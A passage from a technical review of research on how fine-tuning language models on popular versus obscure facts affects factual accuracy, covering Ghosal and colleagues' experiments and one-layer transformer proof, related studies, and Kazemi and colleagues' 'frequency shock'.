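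The random half did far better than FT-Bottom and only slightly worse than FT-Top, so the popular examples must affect the result more than their share of the data would suggest. A random half has about equal numbers of popular and obscure examples, and it would score midway between the other two if each popular example helped by a fixed amount and each obscure one hurt by a fixed amount.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with their mathematical model, in which training on a well-stored fact increases attention to the subject in every question of that type. A few such examples can therefore undo the effect of many obscure ones. Variety could also be part of the explanation, since a random half is more varied than a half made up entirely of obscure subjects. But it can't be all of it, because FT-Top did best of the three and is no more varied in popularity than FT-Bottom.

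For someone building a fine-tuning set, the result for the random half may matter more than the gap between the popular and obscure halves. It suggests that a model fine-tuned on an ordinary mixture of famous and obscure subjects loses little accuracy, and that the danger comes from sets that are almost entirely about obscure subjects. Questions about one small company's products might be an example, although Ghosal and colleagues didn't test anything so specialised.

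Ghosal and colleagues also found that FT-Top did as well as FT-Whole or better, despite having fewer examples. They suggest that the additional, less popular examples could be harmful. This comparison is weaker than the one between halves because the sets differ in size. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that Llama models did best after training on just 240 examples and often got worse with more, whichever level of facts the examples came from. Some of FT-Top's advantage over FT-Whole could therefore come from its smaller size. Comparing a random half with the whole set would help separate the effects of size and popularity, but Ghosal and colleagues don't discuss that comparison.

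### How large the gap is

For MMLU, Ghosal and colleagues give exact figures:

| Model | FT-Top | FT-Bottom | FT-Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 61.4% | 55.6% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% | 59.4% | 67.4% |

FT-Bottom trails FT-Top by 5.8 points for Llama and 9.3 for Mistral, and it trails FT-Whole by 3.2 and 8.0 points. The accompanying text describes FT-Bottom as 7–10% worse than both other sets, which is right for Mistral but too high for Llama. Reading the percentages as relative differences doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because Llama's accuracy with FT-Bottom is 9% below FT-Top but only 5% below FT-Whole.

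The summaries elsewhere in the paper don't fully agree either. In the abstract, Ghosal and colleagues report a harm of 5–10% across the three question sets. In the introduction, they give 7% for MMLU, 6% for PopQA and 4% for EntityQuestions, which is below the abstract's range. The MMLU figure is close to the average of the two models (7.6 points). The detailed results for PopQA and EntityQuestions appear only as curves, so the introduction has the most precise figures for them. Overall, the gap is about 4 to 9 points, depending on the model and the questions.

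The size of the MMLU training sets is also unclear. Ghosal and colleagues define FT-Top as the more popular half of the data, but they write in the introduction that training on the top 30% of MMLU beat the whole set "by up to 2.5%". The table shows nearly the same difference for Llama (2.6 points), and they mention elsewhere that they compared the whole set with the best-performing top subset. The FT-Top row for MMLU may therefore describe the top 30%. If so, they picked the cutoff that worked best for popular facts, which would slightly favor FT-Top unless they did the same for FT-Bottom.

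The MMLU results are also weak evidence about popularity itself, because Ghosal and colleagues sorted these questions by the base model's loss instead of page views. The questions are multiple choice, so a model can score 25% by guessing at random. The largest gap among the exact figures for real models, Mistral's 9.3 points, therefore comes from the set least related to how well known the subjects are.

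It is hard to judge how much chance affected the figures. The MMLU results have margins of 0.2 to 0.5 points, much smaller than the gaps, but no margins are given for PopQA-Controlled. When a training set is small, the choice of examples can greatly affect the results. In their 2024 study, Ye and colleagues drew five sets of 60 examples for each level of facts. For Llama 2 13B trained on facts it never got right, overall accuracy varied between draws with a standard deviation of about 7 points, as large as the gap on PopQA-Controlled. In their 2025 study, which used 1,920 examples, the standard deviation for Llama 3 8B was only 0.4 points. Ghosal and colleagues found a gap in the same direction for both models on all three ordinary question sets, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but the exact size of any one gap is less certain.

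### Whether the model knew the obscure facts

The experiments on real models do not show whether FT-Bottom did worse because its facts were weakly stored or because many were not stored at all. In the abstract for their conference poster, Ghosal and colleagues write that fine-tuning on less popular knowledge the model "already knows" can make it less accurate. They could guarantee that the model already knew the facts in their simulation, where every fact had appeared in pretraining. In the experiments on Llama and Mistral, they did not check which training facts the base model could produce.

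This gap in the evidence matters because FT-Bottom almost certainly contains more unknown facts than FT-Top, and Gekhman and colleagues would expect it to do worse for that reason alone. Ghosal and colleagues could have asked the base model each training question several times, discarded those it never answered correctly, and split the rest by popularity. If FT-Top still did better, unknown facts couldn't explain the difference. The experiments show that choosing popular facts works better for a developer, whatever the reason.

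### Newer and larger models

Both models in these experiments date from 2023 and are small by current standards. It is unclear which Llama model Ghosal and colleagues used. Their abstract names Llama 2 7B, but the experiments section refers to "Llama 7B" and cites the first-generation paper. They chose base models so that earlier fine-tuning would not affect the results. Many people instead fine-tune a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, and the effect could be different for those models.

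No one appears to have published a repetition of the popularity split on a model with more than 7 billion parameters. In the closest repetition, *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a newer but much smaller model, on PopQA questions about capitals. The model answered 26.4% of the test questions correctly after training on places with many page views, and 20.9% after training on places with few. The gap of 5.4 points is close to what Ghosal and colleagues found on PopQA. But Xu and Chen used only one kind of question and did not hold the answers fixed. Their famous places may well have been mostly countries and their obscure ones mostly provinces or districts, in which case the two training sets would differ in more than popularity.

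In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) tested newer models on the same question sets, but sorted the facts by what the model knew. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer to at least one of several prompts containing worked examples. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a later version of Mistral 7B on known or unknown facts. With early stopping, the Llama base model scored 12.1 points higher after training on known facts from EntityQuestions than on unknown ones. The gap was 5.5 points with PopQA and 2.6 points with MMLU. Training for longer widened the PopQA gap to 8.6 points.

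Gong and colleagues also fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of both models. They report that these versions had consistently smaller gaps, but in their own results with early stopping, the gap was smaller only on EntityQuestions and MMLU. On PopQA it was slightly larger (5.8 points against 5.5 for Llama, and 7.0 against 6.1 for Mistral). Earlier fine-tuning seems to offer some protection at best, and it didn't remove the effect.

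Changing the prompt often removed most of the gap. When Gong and colleagues put worked examples before the test questions, some with written-out reasoning, the gap for the Llama base model fell from 12.1 points to 1.9 on EntityQuestions. On PopQA, the copy trained on unknown facts scored about a point higher than the other copy. This suggests that the fine-tuned model still had much of the missing knowledge in its weights but failed to use it. These results are somewhat favorable, however, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of prompts and reported the one that worked best for the copy trained on unknown facts. On MMLU, the prompts widened the gap from 2.6 points to 12.8.

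Ghosal and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on the same kinds of question they had trained on, so their results don't show whether the harm extends to other kinds. Gong and colleagues tested the Llama models they had fine-tuned on EntityQuestions on MMLU, whose questions look very different. The model trained on known facts scored 67.1% and the one trained on unknown facts scored 66.1%. On held-out EntityQuestions questions, the two models were 9 points apart. The damage may therefore mostly affect questions that resemble the training examples.

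The best evidence on a model ten times larger comes from a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, in which the choice of training facts evidently still affected accuracy. They also sorted facts by how reliably the base model completed them, using five levels. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on 1,920 facts that it never got right, or on the same number that it got right more than three quarters of the time. On new questions about the same topics, its average accuracy across the five levels was 40.8% after training on the facts it never got right and 51.8% after training on those it usually did. Training on facts of middling familiarity led to higher accuracy than either. On other topics, the choice between the least and most familiar facts made little difference, with accuracies of 52.9% and 53.3%.

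Whether popularity still matters at that size is harder to predict. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest recent models had stored nearly all the obscure Wikipedia facts they were tested on, so the less popular half of PopQA would probably contain few facts that are new to such a model. If the harm comes mainly from unknown facts, it should mostly disappear. If weakly stored facts are enough to cause it, some of it should remain, because those models still had more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones.

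## Simulation and proof in a one-layer transformer

To test weakly stored facts without unknown ones mixed in, Ghosal and colleagues invented a tiny language in which they controlled how often a model saw each fact. They then explained the result with a mathematical analysis of an even simpler model.

### A language of three-word sentences

Every sentence in the invented language has three tokens: a subject, a relation and an answer, as in "France capital Paris". Ghosal and colleagues pretrained a small transformer (the network behind most current language models) on such sentences. At each step they drew a subject and a relation at random and trained the model on the true answer.

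The researchers drew all relations equally often but drew subjects from a Zipf distribution. The chance of drawing the *i*-th most popular subject is proportional to 1/*i*^α, where the researchers choose α. If α is 0, all subjects are equally common, and a larger α makes the obscure ones rarer. If α is 1, the tenth most popular subject comes up a tenth as often as the most popular one, and with 1,000 subjects, the more popular half appears in about 91% of all sentences.

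For fine-tuning, Ghosal and colleagues replaced each relation token with a prompt token that the model had never seen. This imitates the change from statements to questions, and the model has to learn that the new token calls for the same answers as the old one. They fine-tuned on some facts and tested on others, and every fact in both sets had occurred in pretraining.

The FT-Top copy was about 10 points more accurate than the FT-Bottom copy. The gap doubled when the test expanded from the most popular 5% of subjects to the top 10%, and it remained as the test expanded to more obscure subjects.

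The gap appeared even when the pretrained model could answer every question correctly with the original relation token. A test that prompted the model would have classed all these facts as known, yet the rare ones still made worse training examples. This is the clearest evidence that fine-tuning on rare facts can do harm even when the model knows all of them, although it comes from an artificial language.

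Raising α widened the gap, and lowering it nearly closed it. Pretraining for longer also narrowed the gap, even though the model still saw popular and obscure facts in the same proportion. The harm therefore seems to depend more on how many times the model has seen the obscure facts than on how rare they are compared with the popular ones. Ghosal and colleagues likewise think the harm comes mainly from facts that the model has seen only a few times. They expect many such facts in real language models, because developers typically train on each document only about once.

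In the simulation, all relations are equally common, unlike in real text, so all facts about a given subject appear equally often. The results therefore can't show whether it is better to fine-tune on a rare fact about a famous person or a common fact about an obscure one.

### The model in the proof

Ghosal and colleagues used a transformer with a single layer and a single attention head for their mathematical analysis. Given a subject and a relation, the model divides its attention between the two tokens and looks up how strongly each token points to each possible answer.

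A matrix called W_V, the value matrix, holds these strengths. Each token *t* has a fixed embedding φ(t), a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position that belongs to that token. Multiplying out φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(t) therefore picks one number from the matrix, the strength with which token *t* points to answer *a*. A second matrix, W_KQ, determines the attention. The model's score for an answer is

score(a) = Att_s · φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s) + Att_r · φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(r),

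where Att_s and Att_r are the shares of attention on the subject and the relation, which add up to 1. The model gives the answer with the highest score.

To see how this can store facts, suppose that "France" points to Paris, the euro and French, while "capital" points to Paris, Rome and Tokyo. If the model attends equally to both tokens, Paris gets the highest score because both point to it.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a proof that such a model can memorise any set of facts in which each question has one answer. The proof assumes that the subject and the relation never share more than one answer, which isn't always true. For example, Mozart was born in Salzburg and died in Vienna, and Schubert was born in Vienna. "Mozart" points to both cities, and so does "birthplace", so their construction gives a tie. This problem disappears if no two relations share any answers. It doesn't affect their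 later results, which don't rely on this construction.

### When a model overlooks a fact it has stored

Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact as

S = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s),

which is how strongly the subject alone points to the correct answer. Salience matters at fine-tuning because the prompt token is new. The model hasn't yet learned which answers go with that token, so anything it knows about the answer has to come from the subject.

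As fine-tuning goes on, the prompt token starts to point to answers too. If many of the training answers are "actor", the token for questions about occupations will come to point to "actor". Let *d* be the difference between how strongly the prompt token points to its favourite answer and how strongly it points to the correct one. In their appendix, Ghosal and colleagues prove that the model fails to pick out the correct answer whenever

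Att_s · S ≤ Att_r · d,

where Att_r now stands for the attention on the prompt token. Because the two shares add up to 1, this is the same as Att_s ≤ d/(S + d). The smaller the salience, the less attention the subject has to lose before the stock answer wins.

Suppose the prompt token points to "actor" with strength 1 and to every other occupation with strength 0. Then *d* is 1 for anyone who isn't an actor. Consider two astronomers, a famous one whose occupation has a salience of 9 and an obscure one whose occupation has a salience of 1.2. Assume that neither name points to "actor".

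| Attention on the subject | Famous astronomer: score for "astronomer" | Obscure astronomer: score for "astronomer" | Score for "actor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.36 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 |

The model gets both occupations right when attention is equally divided. When attention on the subject falls to 0.3, it still gets the famous astronomer right but predicts "actor" for the obscure one. Its errors begin at about 0.45 for the obscure astronomer and at 0.10 for the famous one.

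The correct condition is the one in the appendix. The paper's main text gives a simpler one, Att_s ≤ d/S, which omits the factor Att_r. For the famous astronomer, this only changes the limit from 0.10 to 0.11. For the obscure one, the limit would be 0.83, so the model would be wrong even with equally divided attention, which contradicts the table.

That condition guarantees failure, but the model can also fail without it. If the subject's name also points to the stock answer, the model goes wrong sooner. For instance, if the famous astronomer's name pointed to "actor" with strength 5, the limit would be 0.2.

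Ghosal and colleagues call *d* a constant for each relation, but their definition makes it depend on the correct answer too. For an actor, *d* is zero because the correct answer is the stock answer, so the prompt token can't push the model towards a different answer when attention to the subject falls. The facts most at risk therefore have both a weakly stored subject and an uncommon answer. The test on PopQA-Controlled excluded the three most common answers, so it consisted of the kind of questions that this mechanism could make a model get wrong.

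The analysis also fits the finding that the choice of training facts mattered most for questions of medium popularity. The model can still recall a fact with high salience after a large loss of attention. For a fact with a salience below *d*, its answer may already be wrong when attention is equally divided, so a loss of attention doesn't change the result. Only answers about the facts in between change from right to wrong.

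In this account, fine-tuning suppresses facts without erasing them. The value matrix stays the same throughout this example, so the obscure astronomer's occupation is still stored, and the model would get it right again if attention moved back to the subject.

### What one training example does to attention

The argument so far shows only that a loss of attention would do harm, so Ghosal and colleagues also had to show that training on obscure facts causes that loss.

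After each training example, fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more likely. The direction in which attention moves depends on two numbers:

s_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

p_rel = (φ(a) − f)ᵀ W_V φ(p_r)

Here p_r is the prompt token for relation *r*, and *f* is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to the possible answers. The number s_rel is therefore the salience of the fact minus the average strength with which the subject points to the answers the model currently expects. The number p_rel is the same thing for the prompt token. The adjustment to W_KQ is proportional to

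(s_rel − p_rel)(φ(s)φ(p_r)ᵀ − φ(p_r)φ(p_r)ᵀ).

If s_rel is the larger number, attention moves towards the subject. If p_rel is larger, attention moves towards the prompt token.

The published definition of p_rel seems to contain a misprint. It has f(r, p_r), the model's prediction for a relation token followed by a prompt token, with no subject. The derivation in the appendix uses the same prediction in both terms, and working out the derivative by hand confirms this, so both definitions should have f(s, p_r), the prediction for the actual question.

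The two actors from PopQA-Controlled can serve as an example, with invented strengths. Suppose there are only two occupations, actor and astronomer, and the prompt token points to "actor" with strength 1 and to "astronomer" with strength 0. Edwin Wallock's name points to "actor" with strength 0.5 and Vanessa Angel's with strength 3, and neither name points to "astronomer". The difference then simplifies to

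s_rel − p_rel = (1 − q)(S − 1),

where *q* is the probability that the model currently gives to "actor". With attention equally divided, *q* is 0.68 for Wallock and 0.88 for Angel. The difference comes to about −0.16 for Wallock and +0.24 for Angel. Training on Wallock's occupation thus moves attention away from the subject, and training on Angel's moves it towards the subject. Both training answers are true, and the model would have got both right anyway.

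This affects other people because of how the model works out its attention. For each question, W_KQ supplies one number for the subject, k_s, and one for the prompt token, k_p. The share of attention on the subject is

Att_s = exp(k_s) / (exp(k_s) + exp(k_p)).

Training on Wallock lowers k_s for Wallock alone, but it also raises k_p, which the model uses in every question about an occupation. This reduces attention to the subject in all those questions, even when the subject doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. Each step has a small effect, but many steps in the same direction add up. Attention on an untrained subject falls from 0.5 to 0.3 when k_p rises by about 0.85.

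Ghosal and colleagues point out that the argument holds whenever the last token of the prompt isn't specific to the subject, even if the subject doesn't come first. Many real questions meet this condition because they end in a question mark.

Popular facts have the opposite effect, so a few of them can make up for many obscure ones. In the two-actor example, one step on Angel more than cancels one step on Wallock.

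The formula also implies something Ghosal and colleagues don't discuss. The factor 1 − *q* shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the answer, so a very well-known fact has little effect on attention. If the strength for Angel were 9 instead of 3, the difference would be only about 0.05, less than a quarter of what it was. The most useful training facts in this example are therefore stored well, but not so well that the model is already certain of them. Similarly, Ye and colleagues got the best accuracy in 2025 by training on moderately familiar facts. But a model with one layer and two possible answers is too simple to establish that the same mechanism explains their result.

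In the one-layer model, the damage also can't spread to other relations, because each prompt token has its own k_p. Real questions about different relations share most of their words, so the damage should be less contained. Still, Gong and colleagues found that the choice of training facts mattered much more for questions like those in the training set than for the very different questions in MMLU.

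### From frequency to salience

The explanation also needs a link between how often a model sees a fact and how salient the fact becomes. Ghosal and colleagues consider a model whose weights all start at zero and which makes one pass through the pretraining text, one sentence at a time. Let ε be the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and let f_a be the probability that the model currently gives to the fact's answer. Each time the model sees the fact, its salience grows by

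ε · Att_s · (1 − f_a).

Each time the model trains on the same subject with a different answer, the salience shrinks by ε · Att_s · f_a, because that answer becomes more likely.

From this, they prove that a fact that occurs *n* times has a salience of at least *n*c₁ε, where c₁ is a positive number. The proof requires the weights to stay within fixed limits and the fact to make up more than a certain small share of the subject's appearances. The second condition resembles what Kandpal and colleagues found in real text, where many documents about a person didn't help a model with a fact that those documents rarely mentioned.

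The theorem gives only a lower bound, so it shows that a frequent fact can't have low salience. The explanation also requires that a rare fact can't have high salience. Ghosal and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from the same rule. Each occurrence adds at most ε, so a fact that occurs *n* times has a salience of at most *n*ε, provided the subject doesn't have the same answer under another relation.

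The rule also suggests why longer pretraining closes the gap in the simulation. As the model becomes more certain of an answer, 1 − f_a approaches zero and the salience grows more slowly. Popular facts reach this stage early, which gives obscure facts time to catch up.

### What the proof leaves out

Ghosal and colleagues prove separately that frequent facts become salient, that training on a fact can lower attention to all subjects if the fact's salience is low enough, and that lower attention can make the model miss facts, starting with the weakly stored ones. They don't prove that a model fine-tuned on obscure facts will end up less accurate than one fine-tuned on popular facts, although they write in their abstract that they "prove this phenomenon theoretically".

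The proof's main limitation is that it covers only changes to attention, while real fine-tuning also changes the value matrix. At the start of fine-tuning, the prompt token is new and doesn't yet point to any answer. p_rel and *d* are therefore both zero, and the model has no stock answer to fall back on. Fine-tuning can create one only by changing the value matrix. Those changes also strengthen the facts in the training set, and the proof doesn't determine how the two effects balance.

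To check the theory, Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on their invented language, updating both matrices. Attention barely moved for about the first ten steps and began to shift only after the model had learned all the facts. It then moved towards the relation's token until that token received nearly all of it. Accuracy fell steeply, and much further than in the experiments on Llama. Ordinary training can therefore lead to the state that the theory describes. The late shift in attention suggests that stopping early should limit the harm, which fits Gong and colleagues' finding that the gap on PopQA widened with longer training.

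Some of the other simplifications could affect the conclusions more seriously. In the one-layer model, no two embeddings overlap, so training on one subject can't disturb what the model has stored about another. Real models represent many more names than they have dimensions, so their representations have to overlap. The one-layer model also treats every name as a single token, while a real model often has to combine several tokens to identify the subject of a question. Finally, the one-layer model has no feed-forward layers, where much of the earlier research locates stored facts.

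Xu and Chen's one-layer theory includes a feed-forward layer. In it, pretraining stores facts through many different phrasings of each relation, and fine-tuning turns the question format into a trigger for those phrasings. The fine-tuning questions must cover enough of the phrasings, but not every fact. The model then recovers a fact more easily if it saw the fact more often in pretraining and if the relation can be phrased in fewer ways. The theory covers both full fine-tuning and low-rank methods such as LoRA. Xu and Chen agree with Ghosal and colleagues that frequency in pretraining helps, but their theory adds a reason to consider the breadth of the fine-tuning set as well as the popularity of its subjects.

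### Varied text about well-covered people

In the invented language, each fact always appears as the same three tokens, so facts can differ only in frequency. Real text about famous people is more varied as well as more frequent. To study variety, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained models from scratch on short biographies of everyone, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

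In the simplest version, each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order. A model with 124 million parameters trained on these biographies about 540 times and could complete them almost perfectly, but after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

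To find the reason, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. For models trained on one biography per person, the employer classifier was correct about 2% of the time until just before the text named the employer. For models trained on varied biographies, the classifiers were nearly always correct before the text had given any of the attributes. The models trained on single biographies had tied the employer to the preceding sentences, while those trained on varied ones had tied it to the person's name.

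In Ghosal and colleagues' terms, a fact can have low salience even if the model has read it hundreds of times. Their theorem doesn't allow for this because it assumes every occurrence consists of just the subject, the relation and the answer. In real pretraining text, popular entities are probably mentioned both more often and in more varied ways. Page views and document counts don't distinguish frequency from variety.

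Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, and gave each of them five varied biographies. The original people, now the "minority", still had one biography each, with the sentences in random order. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on questions about celebrities and tested it on questions about the minority. Accuracy was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% for a model that had never read about the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, adding celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. The classifier results again suggested a reason: the model now tied the minority's attributes more closely to their names.

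The improvement came from the pretraining text about celebrities rather than from the fine-tuning questions about them. Allen-Zhu and Li report in a footnote that they also fine-tuned on questions about half of the minority and tested on the other half, and that the difference was negligible.

That footnote fits poorly with the claim that obscure facts make worse training examples. It reports almost no difference between fine-tuning on well-covered people and fine-tuning on thinly covered ones, though Allen-Zhu and Li give no figures. A likely explanation is that the thinly covered people were already too familiar to the model for the choice to matter. Each had only one biography, but the model saw it many times, around 90 or more if the researchers used their standard training length. In the simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the gap between fine-tuning on popular facts and on obscure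 ones shrank as the model saw all the facts more often.

When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books, the model still struggled to answer questions about the minority. The celebrity biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the minority's biographies, for example when the minority's sentences always came in the same order and the celebrities' did not. Whether text about famous people helps a real model answer questions about obscure ones may therefore depend on how similar the two kinds of text are.

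### Uneven frequencies and damage from new facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a similar set of invented biographies to follow how a model learns during pretraining. They generated a new biography each time a person came up, so the wording varied for every person. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and learned facts about 64,000 people.

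The model learned in three phases. It first learned which answers are generally likely, such as which cities are common birthplaces. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time while it learned to attend to people's names. Finally, it learned facts about individuals. Early in training, it had paid more attention to the words that indicate the type of fact and less to the name. Ghosal and colleagues attribute much the same imbalance to fine-tuning on obscure facts.

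Zucchet and colleagues tested whether these attention patterns mattered by copying them from a partly trained model into a new one. The new model started learning about individuals without delay when it was given patterns from after the flat period. It learned more slowly with patterns from early in training than with those of an untrained model. This is good evidence that attending to the type of question instead of the name hinders learning facts, though the experiment tested pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

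They also varied how evenly the model saw different people, using the same formula as Ghosal and colleagues, with α from 0 to 1. Uneven frequencies shortened the flat period, most of all when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, but slowed the next phase because the model took longer to learn about the people it rarely saw. The best α was higher when there were more people or less time to train. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model learns from frequently mentioned people how to look up facts by name, and can then apply this to everyone else. This could partly explain why celebrities helped the minority in the experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li.

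In another experiment, a pretrained model was fine-tuned on biographies of people it had never seen. Within a few hundred steps, it got much worse at recalling facts about the people in its pretraining data, and it had barely started to learn about the new ones. Recall fell further when there were more new people. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data reduced how much the model had forgotten by the end, but didn't prevent the initial drop.

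The model's attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so attention imbalance can't be the main cause. Zucchet and colleagues got similar results with a tiny network that had no attention, only one hidden layer that matched names to answers. They conclude that new facts corrupt the old ones in the feed-forward layers. The one-layer model of Ghosal and colleagues has no feed-forward layers, and its embeddings don't overlap, so it couldn't have shown this kind of damage.

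Fine-tuning caused no sudden collapse when the people were rare in the pretraining data rather than new. Zucchet and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, with 8,000 "celebrities" appearing eight times as often as the rest. Their settings imply that it was trained on about 11 biographies of each ordinary person and 89 of each celebrity. The model learned the celebrities' attributes well but got only about 50% right for the ordinary people. Fine-tuning on biographies of the ordinary people raised accuracy on them to nearly 70%.

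This may not mean that only new facts do harm and that rare ones are safe to train on, because the experiment differs from the one by Ghosal and colleagues in two ways. The rise to 70% was for people whose biographies were in the fine-tuning data, so it measures how well the model learned those facts, not how well it answered questions about anyone else. The fine-tuning data also had the same format as the pretraining data. In the explanation by Ghosal and colleagues, the harm begins when a model has to learn how to divide its attention in a new kind of question and uses obscure facts to do so. A model that only reads more biographies doesn't have to learn this, so it could avoid that kind of harm even if their explanation is correct.

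## Experiments on rare and common answers

A fact can have an obscure subject and a common answer, such as Edwin Wallock's occupation, "actor", or a famous subject and a rare answer, such as a film star's birth in a small village. The experiments that sort facts by the subject's page views don't show what happens when the answers are unusually rare or common. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) studied this in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, a year before Ghosal and colleagues published their similarly titled paper.

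### Moscow and Baku

Kazemi and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could build a database of facts by querying a fine-tuned model. They used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model pretrained to fill in gaps in text. Given "Marat Makhmutov was born in" followed by a gap, the untuned model correctly filled in "Moscow". After they fine-tuned it on a set in which five questions about birthplaces had the answer Moscow and another five had the answer Baku, it answered "Baku" instead.

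The two cities appeared equally often in the fine-tuning set, but they don't in ordinary text. In LAMA, a set of questions drawn from Wikidata, Moscow is the answer 13 times and Baku 4 times. Kazemi and colleagues call the resulting error "frequency shock". Fine-tuning shifts the model's answers towards the frequencies in the fine-tuning set, so the model over-predicts rare answers that appear there and under-predicts common ones that appear there too seldom. In the extreme case, which they call "range shift", the model mostly gives answers it saw in fine-tuning, whatever the question. Fine-tuning also teaches the model what kind of answer each question calls for, a benefit called "task learning".

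### Three degrees of mismatch

To see how these effects balance, Kazemi and colleagues built three datasets, each with 30,000 training questions, from existing collections of Wikidata facts. For low mismatch, they trained on one natural sample of Wikidata and tested on another, LAMA. For medium mismatch, they again tested on LAMA but trained on a collection in which every answer to a given kind of question occurs equally often. For high mismatch, they pooled all the facts and divided them so that the training and test sets shared no answers.

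| | Low mismatch | Medium mismatch | High mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct test answers that also occur in training | 83.8% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Correlation between answer counts in training and test | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy, untuned | 35.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy, untuned with ten worked examples | 47.0% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned | 51.9% | 43.6% | 18.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of questions for which the model's top answer is correct, averaged over 41 relations. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 16.7 points with low mismatch and 8.4 points with medium mismatch, but lowered it by 1.5 points with high mismatch. A T5 model with 60 million parameters showed the same pattern, but its accuracy with high mismatch fell much more, from 12.6% to 5.9%.

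The untuned model is a low baseline here too. The fine-tuned model beat the untuned model given worked examples by only 4.9 points with low mismatch and 0.8 points with medium mismatch, and scored 9 points lower with high mismatch.

Some of the gain with low mismatch probably doesn't come from knowledge either. If London is a common birthplace in both the training and test sets, a model can score better by learning to guess London, without recalling anything more about the people. Consistent with this, Kazemi and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from relations whose answers had similar frequencies in the training and test sets.

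The high-mismatch test is the opposite extreme, because every training answer is deliberately wrong. Even so, the correct answer was among the model's five most probable answers for 32.4% of the questions after fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% before. At least some of the correct answers that the model stopped giving had therefore only moved down its ranking.

### Separating the gain from the loss

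Overall accuracy combines the answers that fine-tuning corrects with those it makes wrong. To separate them, Kazemi and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after fine-tuning for each question about where a person was born.

| Questions about birthplaces | Low mismatch | Medium mismatch | High mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before fine-tuning | 115 | 115 | 63 |
| Correct before, wrong after | 26 | 58 | 60 |
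| Wrong before, correct after | 126 | 65 | 2 |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 215 | 122 | 5 |

The second row shows the number of fine-tuning-induced hallucinations, counted almost exactly as the strict definition requires. With medium mismatch, the total rose slightly, from 115 to 122, although the model lost half of the answers it had previously got right. The totals alone do not show this loss.

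Most of the gains came from task learning. The untuned model sometimes gave a year when the answer should have been a place, and often gave a country when it should have been a city. With low mismatch, 115 answers changed from an incorrect place to the correct one, and in 90 of these the untuned model had named the right country.

The losses seem to result from shifted answer frequencies. In 59 of the 60 losses with high mismatch, the model gave an answer from its training set. With medium mismatch, London was the correct answer in 19% of the losses but only 6% of all the questions. Paris, Berlin, Barcelona, Vienna and Brooklyn accounted for another third of the losses but 7% of the questions. In some of these losses, the model's original correct answer may have been a lucky guess.

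Kazemi and colleagues also counted how often the model named ten common places, such as London and Tokyo, and ten rare ones, such as Tirana and Oldham. After fine-tuning with medium mismatch, it named the common places almost a third less often and the rare ones six times as often. Its accuracy when it named a common place rose from 41.2% to 68.5%, while its accuracy when it named a rare place fell from 47.9% to 14.4%.

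These figures imply that correct answers naming a rare place nearly doubled, while wrong answers naming one rose about tenfold. Correct answers naming a common place also rose by about a tenth, because the model had become more selective. Most of the damage in this sample therefore came from wrong answers naming rare places. The labels "rare" and "common" are loose, though. Kazemi and colleagues drew the rare places from answers that occur fewer than 20 times in LAMA, but Moscow, which is on the common list, occurs only 13 times.

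A newer model can also start giving a few answers too often. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on facts it didn't know, then asked it 21,036 questions, using ten different prompts for each. After training on ten facts, the number of distinct answers it gave fell from 48,136 to 22,804. It named Alençon, a town in Normandy, 9,393 times, or about once in every 22 answers. Such over-predicted answers accounted for 29% of the cases in which the model went from always answering a question correctly to never doing so.

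The collapse was worst with very small training sets. After training on 100 unknown facts, the model gave about as many distinct answers as before, and over-predicted answers explained only 5% of these losses. Pletenev and colleagues didn't vary how rare the training answers were, so their experiment can't show whether rarity caused the over-prediction.

### Two remedies

A developer could try to prevent frequency shock by choosing training questions whose answers are as common as those the model will need later. Kazemi and colleagues point out that this conflicts with covering many different answers, because each rare answer makes the training set less like natural text unless the developer also adds a great many questions with common answers. They therefore changed how the model is trained and used.

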